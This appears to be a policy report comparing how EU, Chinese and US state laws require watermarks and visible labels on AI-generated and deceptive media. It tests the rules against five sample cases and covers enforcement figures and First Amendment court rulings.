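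The exemption also covers only the visible label. A newspaper can lawfully publish a reviewed, AI-written article without one, but detection software may still find the provider's hidden mark in the text. Such marks caused an argument in August, when Anthropic gave details of its text watermarking. Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) says many people were upset, even though Google appeared to have been doing something similar with the output of its Gemini models. The complaint has some force for text, where a watermark can expose a writer who used AI honestly and doesn't show whether the article is right. Still, "scarlet letter" is a strong phrase for a mark that nobody sees without a tool.

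### The Digital Services Act's broader test

Article 35(1)(k) of the DSA shows that legislators could have written the AI Act's deep-fake test without mentioning AI. It covers generated or altered images, audio and video that closely resemble real people, things or events and falsely appear authentic or truthful. The AI Act's definition is almost the same, except that it refers to AI. The European Commission confirms that the DSA provision applies regardless of the tool used.

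The legal effect is much weaker. Very large platforms and search engines must assess the systemic risks their services create, such as harm to elections through disinformation, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps against them. Prominently marking deceptive media is one of the listed steps they may take. A platform that did nothing about such media could be in breach of its duty, but one that showed the posts to fewer people instead of labelling them could argue that it had complied.

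The provision doesn't specify the marking's wording either. A platform could use a process label such as "digitally altered" or a harm label such as "misleading", since either would make the item distinguishable. The DSA also mentions giving users an easy way to indicate such content. Deployers can use a platform's labelling tool to meet their duty under the AI Act, as long as the result clearly discloses the use of AI.

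The narrower test is compulsory and the broader one optional for a practical reason. A deployer knows whether it used AI and usually knows for whom it made the content, whereas a platform would have to find and judge posts by strangers. The DSA therefore leaves platforms some choice, but as a result the EU has no compulsory label for deceptive media made without AI.

### Dates, fines and signatures

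Systems that were already on the market had until 2 December to add hidden marks (Jarovsky 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*), so any survey of marked content from the autumn would have included output from many systems that did not yet have to mark anything. Visible labels had no grace period and have been compulsory since 2 August. Deployers don't have to label deep fakes they made before August, but an unreviewed article that AI wrote in July needs a label if a website publishes it in September.

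The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. National authorities do most of the enforcing. The Commission's AI Office is responsible only for systems whose provider also makes the underlying general-purpose model and systems built into a very large platform or search engine.

Anyone who thinks a company has broken the rules can complain to the authorities. But enforcement will depend partly on whether member states designate those authorities properly and give them enough resources, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Authorities do not appear to have issued any fines under Article 50 by early December 2026. That is hardly surprising after four months, and a small national case could easily go unnoticed abroad.

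Companies can also sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 June. It has one section on marking for providers and another on labelling for deployers, with an optional EU icon. The Commission describes the Code as voluntary and says it adds no obligations to those in the Act. Signing still has advantages. When assessing signatories, authorities will concentrate on whether they follow the Code. A company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's. The Commission warns that such a company may also receive more requests for information.

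About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and the European Commission listed 266 on 18 November. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 had signed both. The providers that signed include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Midjourney, the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, are not on the list. Not signing is legal, but they still have to comply with Article 50 wherever it applies to them.

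The deployers that signed include Lufthansa, Bulgari, the National Bank of Romania, several Greek and Lithuanian news sites and many advertising agencies. Few of them seemed likely to publish a fake speech. Their signatures are evidence that ordinary businesses are willing to label their content, but not that labels will appear on the content that worried legislators.

### The five test cases under EU law

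| Case | Provider's hidden mark | Deployer's visible label | Marking by a very large platform under Article 35(1)(k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI video of an invented speech | Required | Required, unless a private person made it in a purely personal capacity | Possible |
| 2. Old flood photo presented as today's | None | None | Probably outside the provision |
| 3. False scene composed by hand | None | None | Possible |
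| 4. Realistic AI illustration beside a true report | Required | Required if readers could take it for a photograph | Possible on the same condition |
| 5. Reporter's article that AI rewrote and an editor checked | Required if AI did more than standard editing | None, if the review was real and somebody holds editorial responsibility | None, since the provision doesn't cover text |

If a political party's staff make the video of the invented speech, they must label it. But the AI Act's duties for deployers do not apply to people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity. The European Commission gives the example of individuals who make deep fakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media. A supporter who makes the video at home and posts it therefore has no duty under Article 50 to label it, even if a million people see it, though other laws, such as those protecting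 a person's image, may still apply. The exclusion ends if the supporter regularly earns money from such posts, so whoever ran Dr Navarro's channel would probably count as a deployer if the videos brought in regular income.

The provider of the AI system must still put a hidden mark in the supporter's video. Whether viewers see a label then depends on the platform, which Article 50 encourages but does not require to help. Article 50 therefore allows the best-known example of a harmful deep fake to circulate without a visible label.

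The illustration and the rewritten article could appear on the same page of a newspaper, under the same editor, and only the illustration would need a label. It would need one even if the report were true, because content can be a deep fake by falsely appearing authentic even if it misrepresents no fact. The editor's approval wouldn't exempt it, since the exemption for human review applies only to text. There is a good argument for this apparent inconsistency. An editor can check AI-written sentences and make them accurate, but checking an illustration can't make it true that a photographer was there. The newspaper could avoid the label by using an illustration that nobody would mistake for a photograph, such as a cartoon.

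Article 50 does not apply to the handmade composite, but it would apply if the person had used an AI tool to add the flames. Inserting objects in a way that changes a picture's meaning goes beyond standard editing, so the tool's provider would have to mark the result, and a professional user would have to label it. Article 35(1)(k) goes further than the AI Act by covering pictures like this even when they are made without AI, so a very large platform could choose to mark the handmade version.

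The flood photo probably falls outside even that provision, because nobody generated or manipulated the picture. A very large platform may still have to deal with such posts under its general duty to reduce the risks of disinformation, but neither law specifically provides for a label on a genuine photograph with a false caption.

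## What does China require, and how has it worked?

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, require a machine-readable mark on all AI-generated content. Companies that supply AI services must add a visible label only if the service might confuse or mislead the public. Platforms must read the hidden marks in files and show viewers a label, which the EU only encourages. The Measures thus combine a method-based rule for marks with a deception-based condition for visible labels, but the condition excludes so little that almost any AI content, including the dragon drawing, needs a visible label once somebody posts it.

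### From "unreal" recordings to everything AI makes

China's first labelling rule took effect on 1 January 2020 and covered only audio and video. People who used deep learning or virtual reality to make "unreal" recordings had to mark them conspicuously, according to China Justice Observer. Like the EU's rule on deep fakes, the requirement depended on both how the content was made and whether it was false.

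*Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), a study from the Oxford China Policy Lab (OCPL), traces how the rules grew from there. Under 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, a platform that discovered unlabelled synthetic content had to label it before distributing it further. In 2022, regulators issued provisions on "deep synthesis", the official term for technology, such as deep learning, that generates or edits content. These provisions extended the rules to text, images and virtual scenes.

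The 2022 provisions also split the duty in two. In AGORA's translation, *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), Article 16 requires providers to mark whatever people produce or edit with their services. Article 17 requires a conspicuous label only from services that "might cause confusion or mislead the public". Other services need only offer a labelling function and tell users about it.

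The Labelling Measures keep this split. Article 5 requires providers to mark the metadata of generated files, whether or not the content is deceptive. Article 4 requires visible labels only from services that fall under Article 17 (translation in AGORA, *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, 2025).

### A condition that excludes very little

Article 17 applies to services that might mislead people, even if a particular picture or text they produce would not. It lists chat and writing tools that simulate a person, voice cloning, face generation, face swapping, and realistic immersive scenes, along with any other service that generates or significantly alters content.

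The mandatory national standard that accompanies the Measures, GB 45438-2025, adds to the list. Its appendix of typical services that may mislead the public includes text-to-image, text-to-video and music generators, according to Geopolitechs' full translation, *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*. A dragon drawing made with an ordinary image generator therefore comes from a listed service, even though nobody would mistake it for a photograph.

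A provider could still contest this, because the appendix is informative rather than binding. Ren (2025), in *New AI Content Labelling Rules in China*, reads it as covering those generators only where they may lead to confusion, and OCPL notes that the rules don't clearly define what counts as confusing. A company whose service makes only cartoons would have a reasonable case. But most image generators can make both a dragon and a fake news photograph, and labelling everything is cheaper than judging each picture.

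The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), describes the duty in two ways in its official questions and answers, translated in Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*. In one answer, it quotes the condition about confusing the public, but in another it tells providers to add visible labels to generated content without mentioning that condition.

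Even when the condition lets a provider omit the visible label, a platform often has to add one later. Under Article 6, a platform must display a notice whenever a file's metadata identifies it as AI-generated, and under Article 10, users must declare any AI-generated content they publish. Neither duty depends on deception. For example, an app that only restores old family photographs must mark its output in the metadata but probably needn't add a visible label, because it doesn't significantly alter the content. If somebody posts a restored photograph with the metadata intact, the platform must still label it. Ren noticed this result in 2025 and asked whether it placed an excessive burden on platforms.

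### Who must do what

| Who | Main duties under the Labelling Measures |
|---|---|
| Provider of an AI service | Mark the metadata of every generated file. Add a visible label if the service might mislead the public. Explain the labelling rules in the user agreement. |
| App store | Before listing an app, ask whether it offers generative AI and check its labelling materials. |
| Platform | Check uploaded files for marks, display notices, add its own details to the metadata, and give users a labelling tool. |
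| User | Declare AI-generated content when posting it and label it with the platform's tool. |

China prohibits anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding a label, or supplying tools for doing so. The user's duty has no exception for private individuals, so unlike Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, it covers a political supporter who makes a fake speech at home.

A platform's notice must show how strong the evidence of AI generation is. If the metadata identifies the file as AI-generated, the platform states this as a fact. If the metadata has no such mark but the user has declared AI use, the platform says that the content may be AI-generated. If there is neither a mark nor a declaration but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, it says that it suspects AI. The platform records the category in the metadata as 1, 2 or 3.

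A user who admits to using AI gets only a "may be" label. This is reasonable because a user's word is weaker evidence than a provider's record, and people sometimes call genuine footage AI-made.

### Must platforms look for unmarked AI content?

Sources disagree about whether China's rules require platforms to detect AI-generated content. OCPL writes that platforms "must actively detect" it, and the law-firm blog Inside Privacy (2025) also reads the rules as requiring detection mechanisms. But Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's Network Management Technology Bureau, wrote in February 2026 that the system does not make detection mandatory, because platforms differ in their ability to recognise AI content (translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*).

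The text of Article 6 supports Yu. Platforms must check the metadata and label unmarked content if they detect traces of AI in it. No clause requires them to look for such traces or sets a share of AI content that they must find. A platform with no detection software could comply by reading metadata, acting on users' declarations and labelling whatever else it noticed. OCPL itself notes that China has no binding standard for how well platforms must detect AI content.

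Large platforms do look for undeclared AI content, however. Xiaohongshu, a social media app also called RedNote, announced that it would label AI content it detected and restrict the reach of posts whose creators had not declared it, according to TMTPost's *RedNote to Restrict Distribution of Unmarked AI-Generated Content* (2026). Creators who declare their AI content should therefore keep their audience. For short videos, the CAC has since told platforms to check the labels on new uploads more closely and to go back through old ones, which comes close to a duty to search.

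### Output without a visible label

Article 9 lets users ask a provider for output with no visible label. The provider may agree if its user agreement makes clear that the user is responsible for labelling. The provider must also keep logs, including who received the content, for at least six months. The hidden mark stays in the file. In its answers, the CAC adds that the user must declare the AI use and attach a visible label before publishing, so Article 9 delays the visible label until publication.

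Users can have honest reasons to want output without a visible label. OCPL gives the example of an artist who is happy to disclose AI use but doesn't want a large notice across the picture. Some providers also make money from leaving the label off. Jimeng AI, ByteDance's image and video generator, labels the output of free users but not that of paying subscribers. The Measures don't forbid charging for this.

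People planning to deceive have the most reason to request a copy without a visible label. The logs are supposed to deter such people by recording who received the file, but they don't protect viewers who see the video before anyone investigates.

### What GB 45438-2025 specifies

The standard requires written labels to contain "AI" or "artificial intelligence" together with "generated" or "synthesised". This is a process label, and because it always mentions AI, it avoids the misreading of "artificial" that Wittenberg and colleagues found among Chinese respondents.

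On images and video, the label's letters must be at least 5% as tall as the shortest side, or 54 pixels on a standard 1,920 by 1,080 frame. A video must show the label for at least two seconds from its opening frame. Text can carry a small raised "AI" at its beginning, middle or end.

Audio must include either a spoken notice or the rhythm short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". Yu defends the rhythm as concise and suitable for clips too short for a spoken warning. But it only informs listeners who have learned what it means.

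The compulsory hidden mark is a metadata field that records whether the content is, may be or is suspected of being AI-generated. It also holds the provider's name or code, a unique number for the item, and the same details for the latest platform to distribute it. Watermarks are optional because the CAC decided that watermarking media files and hiding marks in the text itself were still technically difficult or might raise companies' costs. This burdens small companies less than the EU's approach does, but it makes the system depend on metadata, which ordinary reposting often destroys.

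### What the results show

Four months after the Measures took effect, major AI services had labelled more than 150 billion items and platforms had put notices on more than 220 million, according to preliminary statistics in Yu's article. Platforms therefore added about one notice for every 680 items the services labelled. The larger figure includes text, and people presumably never post most of what chatbots write for them, so the gap doesn't mean that platforms missed the rest.

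These figures are good evidence that big companies built labelling systems quickly. They don't measure coverage, because Yu doesn't estimate how much AI content went unlabelled or how many notices were wrong. They also come from the regulator that runs the system.

Yu also reports a survey of internet users, which the secretariat of the national cybersecurity standards committee carried out a month after the rules took effect. In it, 76.4% of respondents said they had clearly noticed more labels, and 60% thought that labels alerted them effectively and helped them identify AI content. Yu doesn't give the sample size or explain how the secretariat chose respondents. Even if the sample was representative, the 60% figure measures opinion, and respondents could be wrong about how much labels help them.

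State media have been more critical than one might expect. Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026) repeats the official totals and opens with a hotel owner whose unlabelled AI video of a "new Maybach" led old friends to call asking for loans. It also describes a grey market in removing labels, platforms with differing standards, and experts who want clearer penalties. The Labelling Measures set no fines themselves, and Article 13 leaves penalties to other laws.

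Outside observers could still easily find unlabelled AI videos after repeated campaigns. In early June 2026, OCPL's researcher saw many clearly AI-generated videos without labels on Xiaohongshu and on WeChat's video channels. A researcher from the newsletter ChinaTalk had found the same on Xiaohongshu in February. Neither took a random sample, so we can't estimate from their reports what share of AI videos lacks a label.

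Platforms also mislabel human work as AI-generated. OCPL describes users who complained that platforms had flagged their own writing as AI-generated, and digital artists whose work kept receiving "may contain AI" notices. Some artists began livestreaming their process to prove that they had made the work. For an artist who sells handmade work, a wrong process label is a false statement about the product. The Measures give no specific right to appeal such a label.

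### Labels for staged videos

In 2026, China extended compulsory labelling beyond AI. The CAC ordered platforms to make everyone choose a label before uploading a short video, as Xinhua's *China mandates content labeling for short videos* (2026) reported in May. The choices are fictional or dramatised content, AI-generated content, marketing, reposted content, personal opinion, and "no label required", which viewers don't see. According to Yang (2026), in *China's internet regulator announces new video standards*, the CAC acted because unlabelled fictional stories, staged marketing and AI content were misleading the public.

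The "fictional" label applies whatever tool made the video, so it covers a staged street fight filmed with an ordinary camera, which no AI label would. This rule is much closer to a deception-based one than anything in the Labelling Measures, though not entirely, because an obvious comedy sketch needs the label too. The person posting must add the label, and the CAC relies on platforms to correct those who don't.

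Uploaders have to pick one option, even when more than one applies. An AI-made drama is both fictional and AI-generated, but if its creator picks "fictional", the label doesn't show viewers that AI was used. The Labelling Measures would still require the creator to declare the AI use.

Compliance was mixed at first. 央视新闻, the state broadcaster's news service, tested 12 platforms and reported in *六类标注必选其一 短视频溯源监管再加码* (2026) that ten forced uploaders to choose a label. The other two, JD.com and Baidu's publishing platform Baijiahao, let the reporter post without choosing one.

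*短视频内容标注不规范？* (崔, 2026) reports that by July platforms had removed 241,000 videos that broke the labelling rules, acted against 21,000 accounts, and corrected or added labels 1.275 million times, all in about two months. That is about five labels corrected or added for each video removed. The cases the CAC publicised were all staged stories, such as a single father delivering takeaways with his child and a Bentley owner rescuing abandoned newlyweds on a motorway, and the descriptions of them don't mention AI.

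A stricter rule for AI-made fiction took effect in September. Makers of micro-dramas, which are serials with very short episodes, must now put a prominent notice in every episode that they used AI to generate or produce, according to 香港中通社's *中國9月起施行新規* (2026). Viewers already know that a drama is fiction, so the notice can only be about how it was made.

### Punishing missing labels and punishing falsehood

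Chinese authorities often announce labelling enforcement together with other action against AI misuse. The clearest labelling case came on 28 April 2026, when the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) found that two ByteDance apps, Jianying and Maoxiang, and the Jimeng AI website had failed to implement the required identification measures. The CAC ordered them to comply and penalised those responsible, but gave no details of the penalties (Chen and Cash, 2026, *China’s cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling*). It is unclear whether Jimeng's paid label-free option played any part in the case.

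The largest totals come from a national campaign against AI misuse that began in April, and they mostly concern problems other than labelling. 香港中通社's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026) reports that the first phase removed more than 6 million items and dealt with over 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents. The second phase had removed another 5.61 million items by 2 September. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) lists the campaign's targets as false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation, and harm to minors. AI services also tightened their labelling during the campaign, but the CAC hasn't published how many removals involved a missing label, so the totals can't be used to measure labelling enforcement.

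The police concentrate on falsehood. In August they publicised 14 cases of online rumours about businesses, according to Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026). Two men had made fake car-crash videos with AI. A third had falsely claimed that a company's genuine video of a car drifting was AI-generated, so his offence involved no AI content. Most of those involved received administrative penalties, and one faced criminal charges.

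A label doesn't make a deepfake lawful either, because it doesn't replace the consent of the person depicted. *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (刘, 2026) reports that the Supreme People's Court issued guidelines in September that bar anyone from creating or distributing a recognisable digital replica of another person without consent.

### The official rationale and the censorship concern

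The CAC says it aims to help people recognise false information at a reasonable cost to companies. It also wants to establish which content AI generated, who generated it and where it came from. Who generated a picture and where it came from are more than a viewer needs to know.

China's 2022 provisions also require providers to verify users' real identities, review what users type and what the system produces, and report "illegal or negative information" to the authorities. Their services must follow the "correct political direction", and nobody may use them to harm the nation's image. Each generated file has a number that identifies its provider, and the provider knows its users by name, so the authorities could trace a satirical video to the person who made it, perhaps quickly. Researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong University told Xinhua that tracing responsibility in one investigation of AI-made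 fake news took 12 hours, compared with an earlier average of 72.

China has also banned "fake news" made with these tools since the 2019 rules. The Jakarta Post (2019) noted that people had stretched the term to cover anything from a mistake to a parody. The short-video campaign shows how easily a rule against deception can expand to cover other harms. The CAC muted or closed some accounts over staged quarrels between wives and mothers-in-law, complaining among other things that the videos increased social anxiety, which videos of real quarrels might also do.

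One argument for method-based rules is that they keep officials out of disputes about truth. The Chinese case weakens that argument, because such rules keep officials out only if they have no other power to settle those disputes, and Chinese officials have a great deal of that power. This does not make an "AI-generated" notice a form of censorship, and fraud and impersonation are real problems in China as elsewhere.

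### The five test cases under Chinese rules

| Case | Hidden mark | Visible AI label | Other rules that may apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI video of an invented speech | Required | Required, even from a private person | Consent to use a likeness; false information |
| 2. Old flood photo presented as today's | None | None | False information; "reposted" label if it is a short video |
| 3. False scene composed by hand | None | None, unless a platform wrongly suspects AI | False information; "fictional" label if it is a short video |
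| 4. Realistic AI illustration beside a true report | Required | Required in practice | Any special rules for news |
| 5. Reporter's article that AI rewrote and an editor checked | Required in a generated file | Probably required | Any special rules for news |

China goes furthest beyond the EU in the case of the invented speech. The provider, the person posting and the platform each have a duty to label it, so viewers may still see a label if one of them fails. But if the supporter gets an unlabelled copy under Article 9, loses the metadata and declares nothing, the label depends on whether the platform detects that the speech is AI-generated.

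The flood photo again falls outside the AI rules. If the poster turns it into a short video, "reposted content" would be an accurate label, but it wouldn't tell viewers that the flood happened years ago. For a short video of the handmade composite, the label "fictional" would correct the mistake viewers would otherwise make, but the composite needs no label if it is posted as a still picture.

A Chinese newspaper would have to label its AI illustration even if it were a cartoon, unlike a European one, because the platform's duty doesn't depend on realism. The rewritten article would probably need a label too, because the Measures have no exemption for human review and set no minimum amount of AI use. But if the editor pastes the text into a new page, the metadata stays in the old file, and readers will learn about the AI use only if the newspaper declares it.

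## What do US states require, and what do courts allow?

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU and Chinese rules, so states have written their own. California's AI Transparency Act requires a machine-readable mark when AI creates or alters an image, video or audio recording. Other state laws apply where a fake could do particular damage, mainly in elections and advertising. Federal judges have blocked election laws in California and Montana on First Amendment free-speech grounds. A law based on how content was generated is probably less vulnerable to these objections, but not immune.

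### California's AI Transparency Act

The California Legislature passed the act in 2024 as SB 942. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved its start from January to August 2026 and added later duties for platforms and camera makers, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), a law firm's summary. The version that took effect on 2 August lasted 59 days. SB 1000 then replaced it, and Morrison Foerster describe these changes:

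| | From 2 August 2026 | From 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of systems with over a million monthly visitors or users | Providers of any generative AI system publicly accessible in California |
| Machine-readable mark | Required on images, video and audio | Still required, except after minor edits, and must also record whether AI created or altered the content |
| Visible label | Provider must offer users the option | No duty |
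| Free public tool | "AI detection tool" | "Disclosure verification tool", which a third party may supply |
| Exemptions | Games, television, streaming, films and interactive experiences that users don't generate | Only games that users don't generate, plus assistive technology until 2029 |

Neither version covers text, and neither contains a test for deception, so a provider must mark a drawing of a dragon as well as a fake recording of a speech. A rule based on how content was made can cover a lot. Without the exemption for assistive technology, for example, a recording of somebody who speaks through a synthetic voice could carry the same mark as a clone of a politician's voice.

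Dropping the user threshold closes a gap, because someone planning to deceive could have chosen a small service that had no duty to mark anything. It also puts the duty on small developers who may have no compliance staff, though they can send people to someone else's verification tool instead of building one.

The tool's new name is more accurate than the old one because the tool checks for a mark from a particular provider's system, rather than determining from the pixels whether AI made a picture. A person with a suspicious image may therefore have to try several companies' tools, and the image could still be AI-made even if none of them finds a mark.

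Some providers license their systems to other companies, which might switch off the marking. A provider that knows a licensee has done this has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee, who then has 96 hours to restore the marking or stop using the system. The provider has no duty to check on licensees, so this procedure starts only if somebody tells the provider.

Removing the visible-label option probably did little to help deceivers, who could always choose not to use it. Honest users can still write "AI-generated" under a picture themselves. When users don't add a label, what viewers see will depend largely on platforms.

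### Platforms in 2027 and cameras in 2028

From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must detect provenance data embedded in content and show it clearly to users. This resembles the Chinese rule for platforms and goes further than EU law. Websites that host AI systems may no longer knowingly offer systems that don't add the required marks.

A gap in the original law would have weakened this arrangement. Platforms only had to read provenance data that followed widely adopted standards, but AI providers could use marks that didn't. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026) includes a statement from the bill's author warning that platforms would never pass such marks on to users. SB 1000 now requires marks to follow recognised industry standards or be compatible with them.

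The marks must also survive until a platform reads them. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced that Governor Newsom had signed a ban on deleting digital watermarks, along with a provision on access to metadata.

From 2028, makers of cameras and other recording devices must give users the option to include provenance data in what they capture, and the option must be on by default. Neither the EU's Article 50 nor China's Labelling Measures has a similar requirement. The requirement could help with cheapfakes such as the old flood photo. But photographs from older cameras will lack this data, and viewers may come to distrust them because of it.

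The committee's analysis sums up California's plan as labelling all AI content "fake", labelling much real content "real", and displaying both labels prominently. But the mark records which system made or altered a file and when, not whether the content is true. An AI illustration of a true event is no more deceptive than a painting of one. If a committee that specialises in the subject describes the mark as a judgement about truth, ordinary viewers may well read it that way too.

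State authorities can seek $5,000 per violation per day, so a violation that lasts 30 days could cost $150,000. Private individuals can't sue under the act. A company that already complies with EU law may have little extra work. In the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the chairs of the EU working group on marking describe their rules as aligned with California's. But they said this before SB 1000 changed the act, and the EU also requires marks on text.

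### Laws on election deepfakes

In July 2024, Elon Musk shared a video in which an AI clone of Kamala Harris's voice called her a "diversity hire". Musk said two days later that it was satire. Its maker, Christopher Kohls, posts political parodies under the name "Mr Reagan". Governor Newsom responded that manipulating a voice in this way "should be illegal" (Spoto, 2025, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*). That year, California passed AB 2839, which banned people from distributing certain deceptive election content, and AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label such content. A third law, AB 2355, covers AI-altered campaign advertisements.

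Minnesota had already made it a crime to distribute some election deepfakes. Its statute and AB 2839 differ from the AI Transparency Act on nearly every point:

| | AB 2839 as passed | Minnesota's election deepfake law | AI Transparency Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use | Not necessary, since any digital creation or alteration can count | Not necessary, if production depends substantially on "technical means" | Necessary |
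| Realism | A reasonable person would take it for an authentic record | A reasonable person would believe that somebody said or did what it shows | Irrelevant |
| Harm or intent | Likely to harm a candidate or falsely undermine confidence in an election | Intended to injure a candidate or influence the result | Irrelevant |
| Timing | From 120 days before an election, with some content covered for 60 days afterwards | Within 90 days before a party's nominating convention, or once absentee voting has begun | All year |
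| Satire | Allowed with a label stating that somebody has manipulated the content | No exception | No exception |

These election statutes also cover content made without AI, although people often call them AI laws. Someone who alters a candidate's photograph by hand can violate either one. Both use the content's effect on a reasonable person as the test, whereas the European Commission's test also protects people who are easier to fool.

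In *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*, Shapanka, a lawyer at the firm Covington, finds no consensus among state laws on AI in elections and no federal rules on the subject. A campaign that runs the same advertisement in several states may therefore need to check it against several definitions of a deepfake.

### Synthetic people in advertisements

Laws on AI in advertising cover AI use in settings where people are likely to draw a false conclusion. California's legislature passed one such bill, SB 1050, in 2026. It was awaiting the governor's decision in mid-September, when Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) described it in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*. The bill requires a clear and conspicuous disclosure in any advertisement that prominently includes a "synthetic performer", meaning a digital human made at least partly with generative AI and not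 recognisable as a particular real person.

New York passed a law on synthetic performers in 2025. A California bill differs from it in several ways. For example, the bill covers audio-only advertisements, so a synthetic voice praising a mattress on the radio would need a disclosure under the bill but not under New York's law.

These measures apply even when the advertisement's claims are true, so an ad in which an invented woman accurately lists a mattress's dimensions still needs a disclosure. Legislators are concerned that viewers will falsely believe a real person is speaking, and perhaps that she has slept on the mattress. This is a sensible place to require a process label, since advertisers often use people because viewers trust other people's experience.

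Tobey and colleagues explain that another Californian bill, SB 1111, protects recognisable people by extending existing laws against unauthorised impersonation to digital replicas. As in China, a label doesn't replace the consent of the person depicted.

### Speech restrictions based on content

US courts apply "strict scrutiny", a test that few laws pass, to laws that regulate speech because of its topic or message. The state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and uses the least restrictive means of doing so.

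On 29 August 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California permanently blocked AB 2839 in *Kohls v. Bonta*. Judge John Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. The state's examples included robocalls, allegedly in President Biden's voice, that urged people not to vote in the 2024 New Hampshire primary. But Mendez ruled that the law restricted far more speech than necessary.

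AB 2839 singled out speech by topic, since it applied to candidates, election officials and voting equipment. It also discriminated by viewpoint, because a fake video of a candidate drunk at a rally could be illegal, while one of her rescuing a child from a river would not be, since it could only help her. And it treated speakers differently, letting candidates post deepfakes of themselves with a disclaimer while banning others from posting similar material.

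California argued that AB 2839 resembled long-accepted rules against defamation and fraud. The court replied that defamation law generally requires actual harm, whereas AB 2839 applied to content that was "reasonably likely" to cause it. Fraud requires that somebody relied on the falsehood or suffered an injury, but any recipient could sue for damages under the law, even if the content had neither fooled nor harmed them. The court also relied on *United States v. Alvarez*, a 2012 Supreme Court decision which established that the First Amendment can protect even deliberate lies.

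A legislature could fix several of these faults by covering flattering fakes, applying one rule to everybody and letting only injured candidates sue. But the court also held that the statute was content-based because it separated acceptable from unacceptable speech by its purported truth or falsity. That objection would be much harder to avoid, because any deception-based rule draws the same distinction. If other courts follow this reasoning, a state that copied the EU's deep-fake test and applied it to ordinary political posts would probably face strict scrutiny, even if it treated all speakers equally.

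The court suggested that California had narrower options. It could target false statements about the time, place or manner of voting, or falsehoods that actually cause voter interference, coercion or intimidation. It could also pay for public education or encourage fact-checking. An expert for the challengers testified that Community Notes and Grok, an AI chatbot on X, were already providing scalable solutions. California's expert testified that deepfakes spread too quickly for governments to counter. Both claims can be true, because a service can write many correct notes and still publish most of them too late. But California had the burden of proof, and the court found no substantial evidence that the alternatives wouldn't work.

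A law that requires a label instead of banning the content may still be unconstitutional. Montana requires disclaimers on negative political advertisements with AI-generated content, and a judge ruled that the law is likely unconstitutional, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). A political committee called Accountability in State Government had sent out flyers with photographs of candidates altered to add pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained, and the state's political practices commissioner began investigating but later said he would dismiss the complaints.

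The federal court ruled anyway, holding on 16 September 2026 that the law was probably an unconstitutional restriction based on content and viewpoint (AI Challenge Watch, *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*). The judge protected only the committee and its treasurer, so Montana can still enforce the law against others. But the practical effect may be wider. Ambarian (2026) reported in *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads* that voters could see more AI in advertisements in the following weeks.

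The Montana decision is preliminary, and California has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for both states. In March, two free-speech groups supported the challengers in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026). The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026. When it rules, its reasoning will matter for Montana's law as well as California's.

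### Compelled disclosure

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people say things. AB 2839 allowed satirists to publish realistic fakes if they added a label saying the content had been digitally manipulated. Judge Mendez found that the label requirement probably compelled speech unconstitutionally when he first blocked the law in October 2024.

The required label was an accurate process label. It didn't make satirists describe their work as false or harmful, but the requirement still failed in court. Satirists often depend on the audience working out the joke, and a notice at the start can spoil it. The label also had to be at least as large as the largest other text, so it could fill the screen. A state might do better by requiring a small, discreet label, as the EU tries to do with its lighter rule for art and satire.

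Courts generally allow laws that require "paid for by" notices on political advertisements. States can point out that US voters are used to these notices and that an AI notice would take up no more room. But a funding notice applies whether an advertisement praises or attacks a candidate, while Montana required its disclaimer only on negative ones. A law that required the same short notice on every AI-made campaign advertisement would avoid the objection that it singles out negative ones, and would be closer to a method-based rule.

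Kohls, who could object to the label that California required, also challenged Minnesota's law. In January 2025, a federal judge denied his request to block it because he lacked standing, meaning the right to bring the case. Kohls chooses to mark his videos as parody, so a reasonable viewer would not believe them, and he was therefore not at risk under the law.

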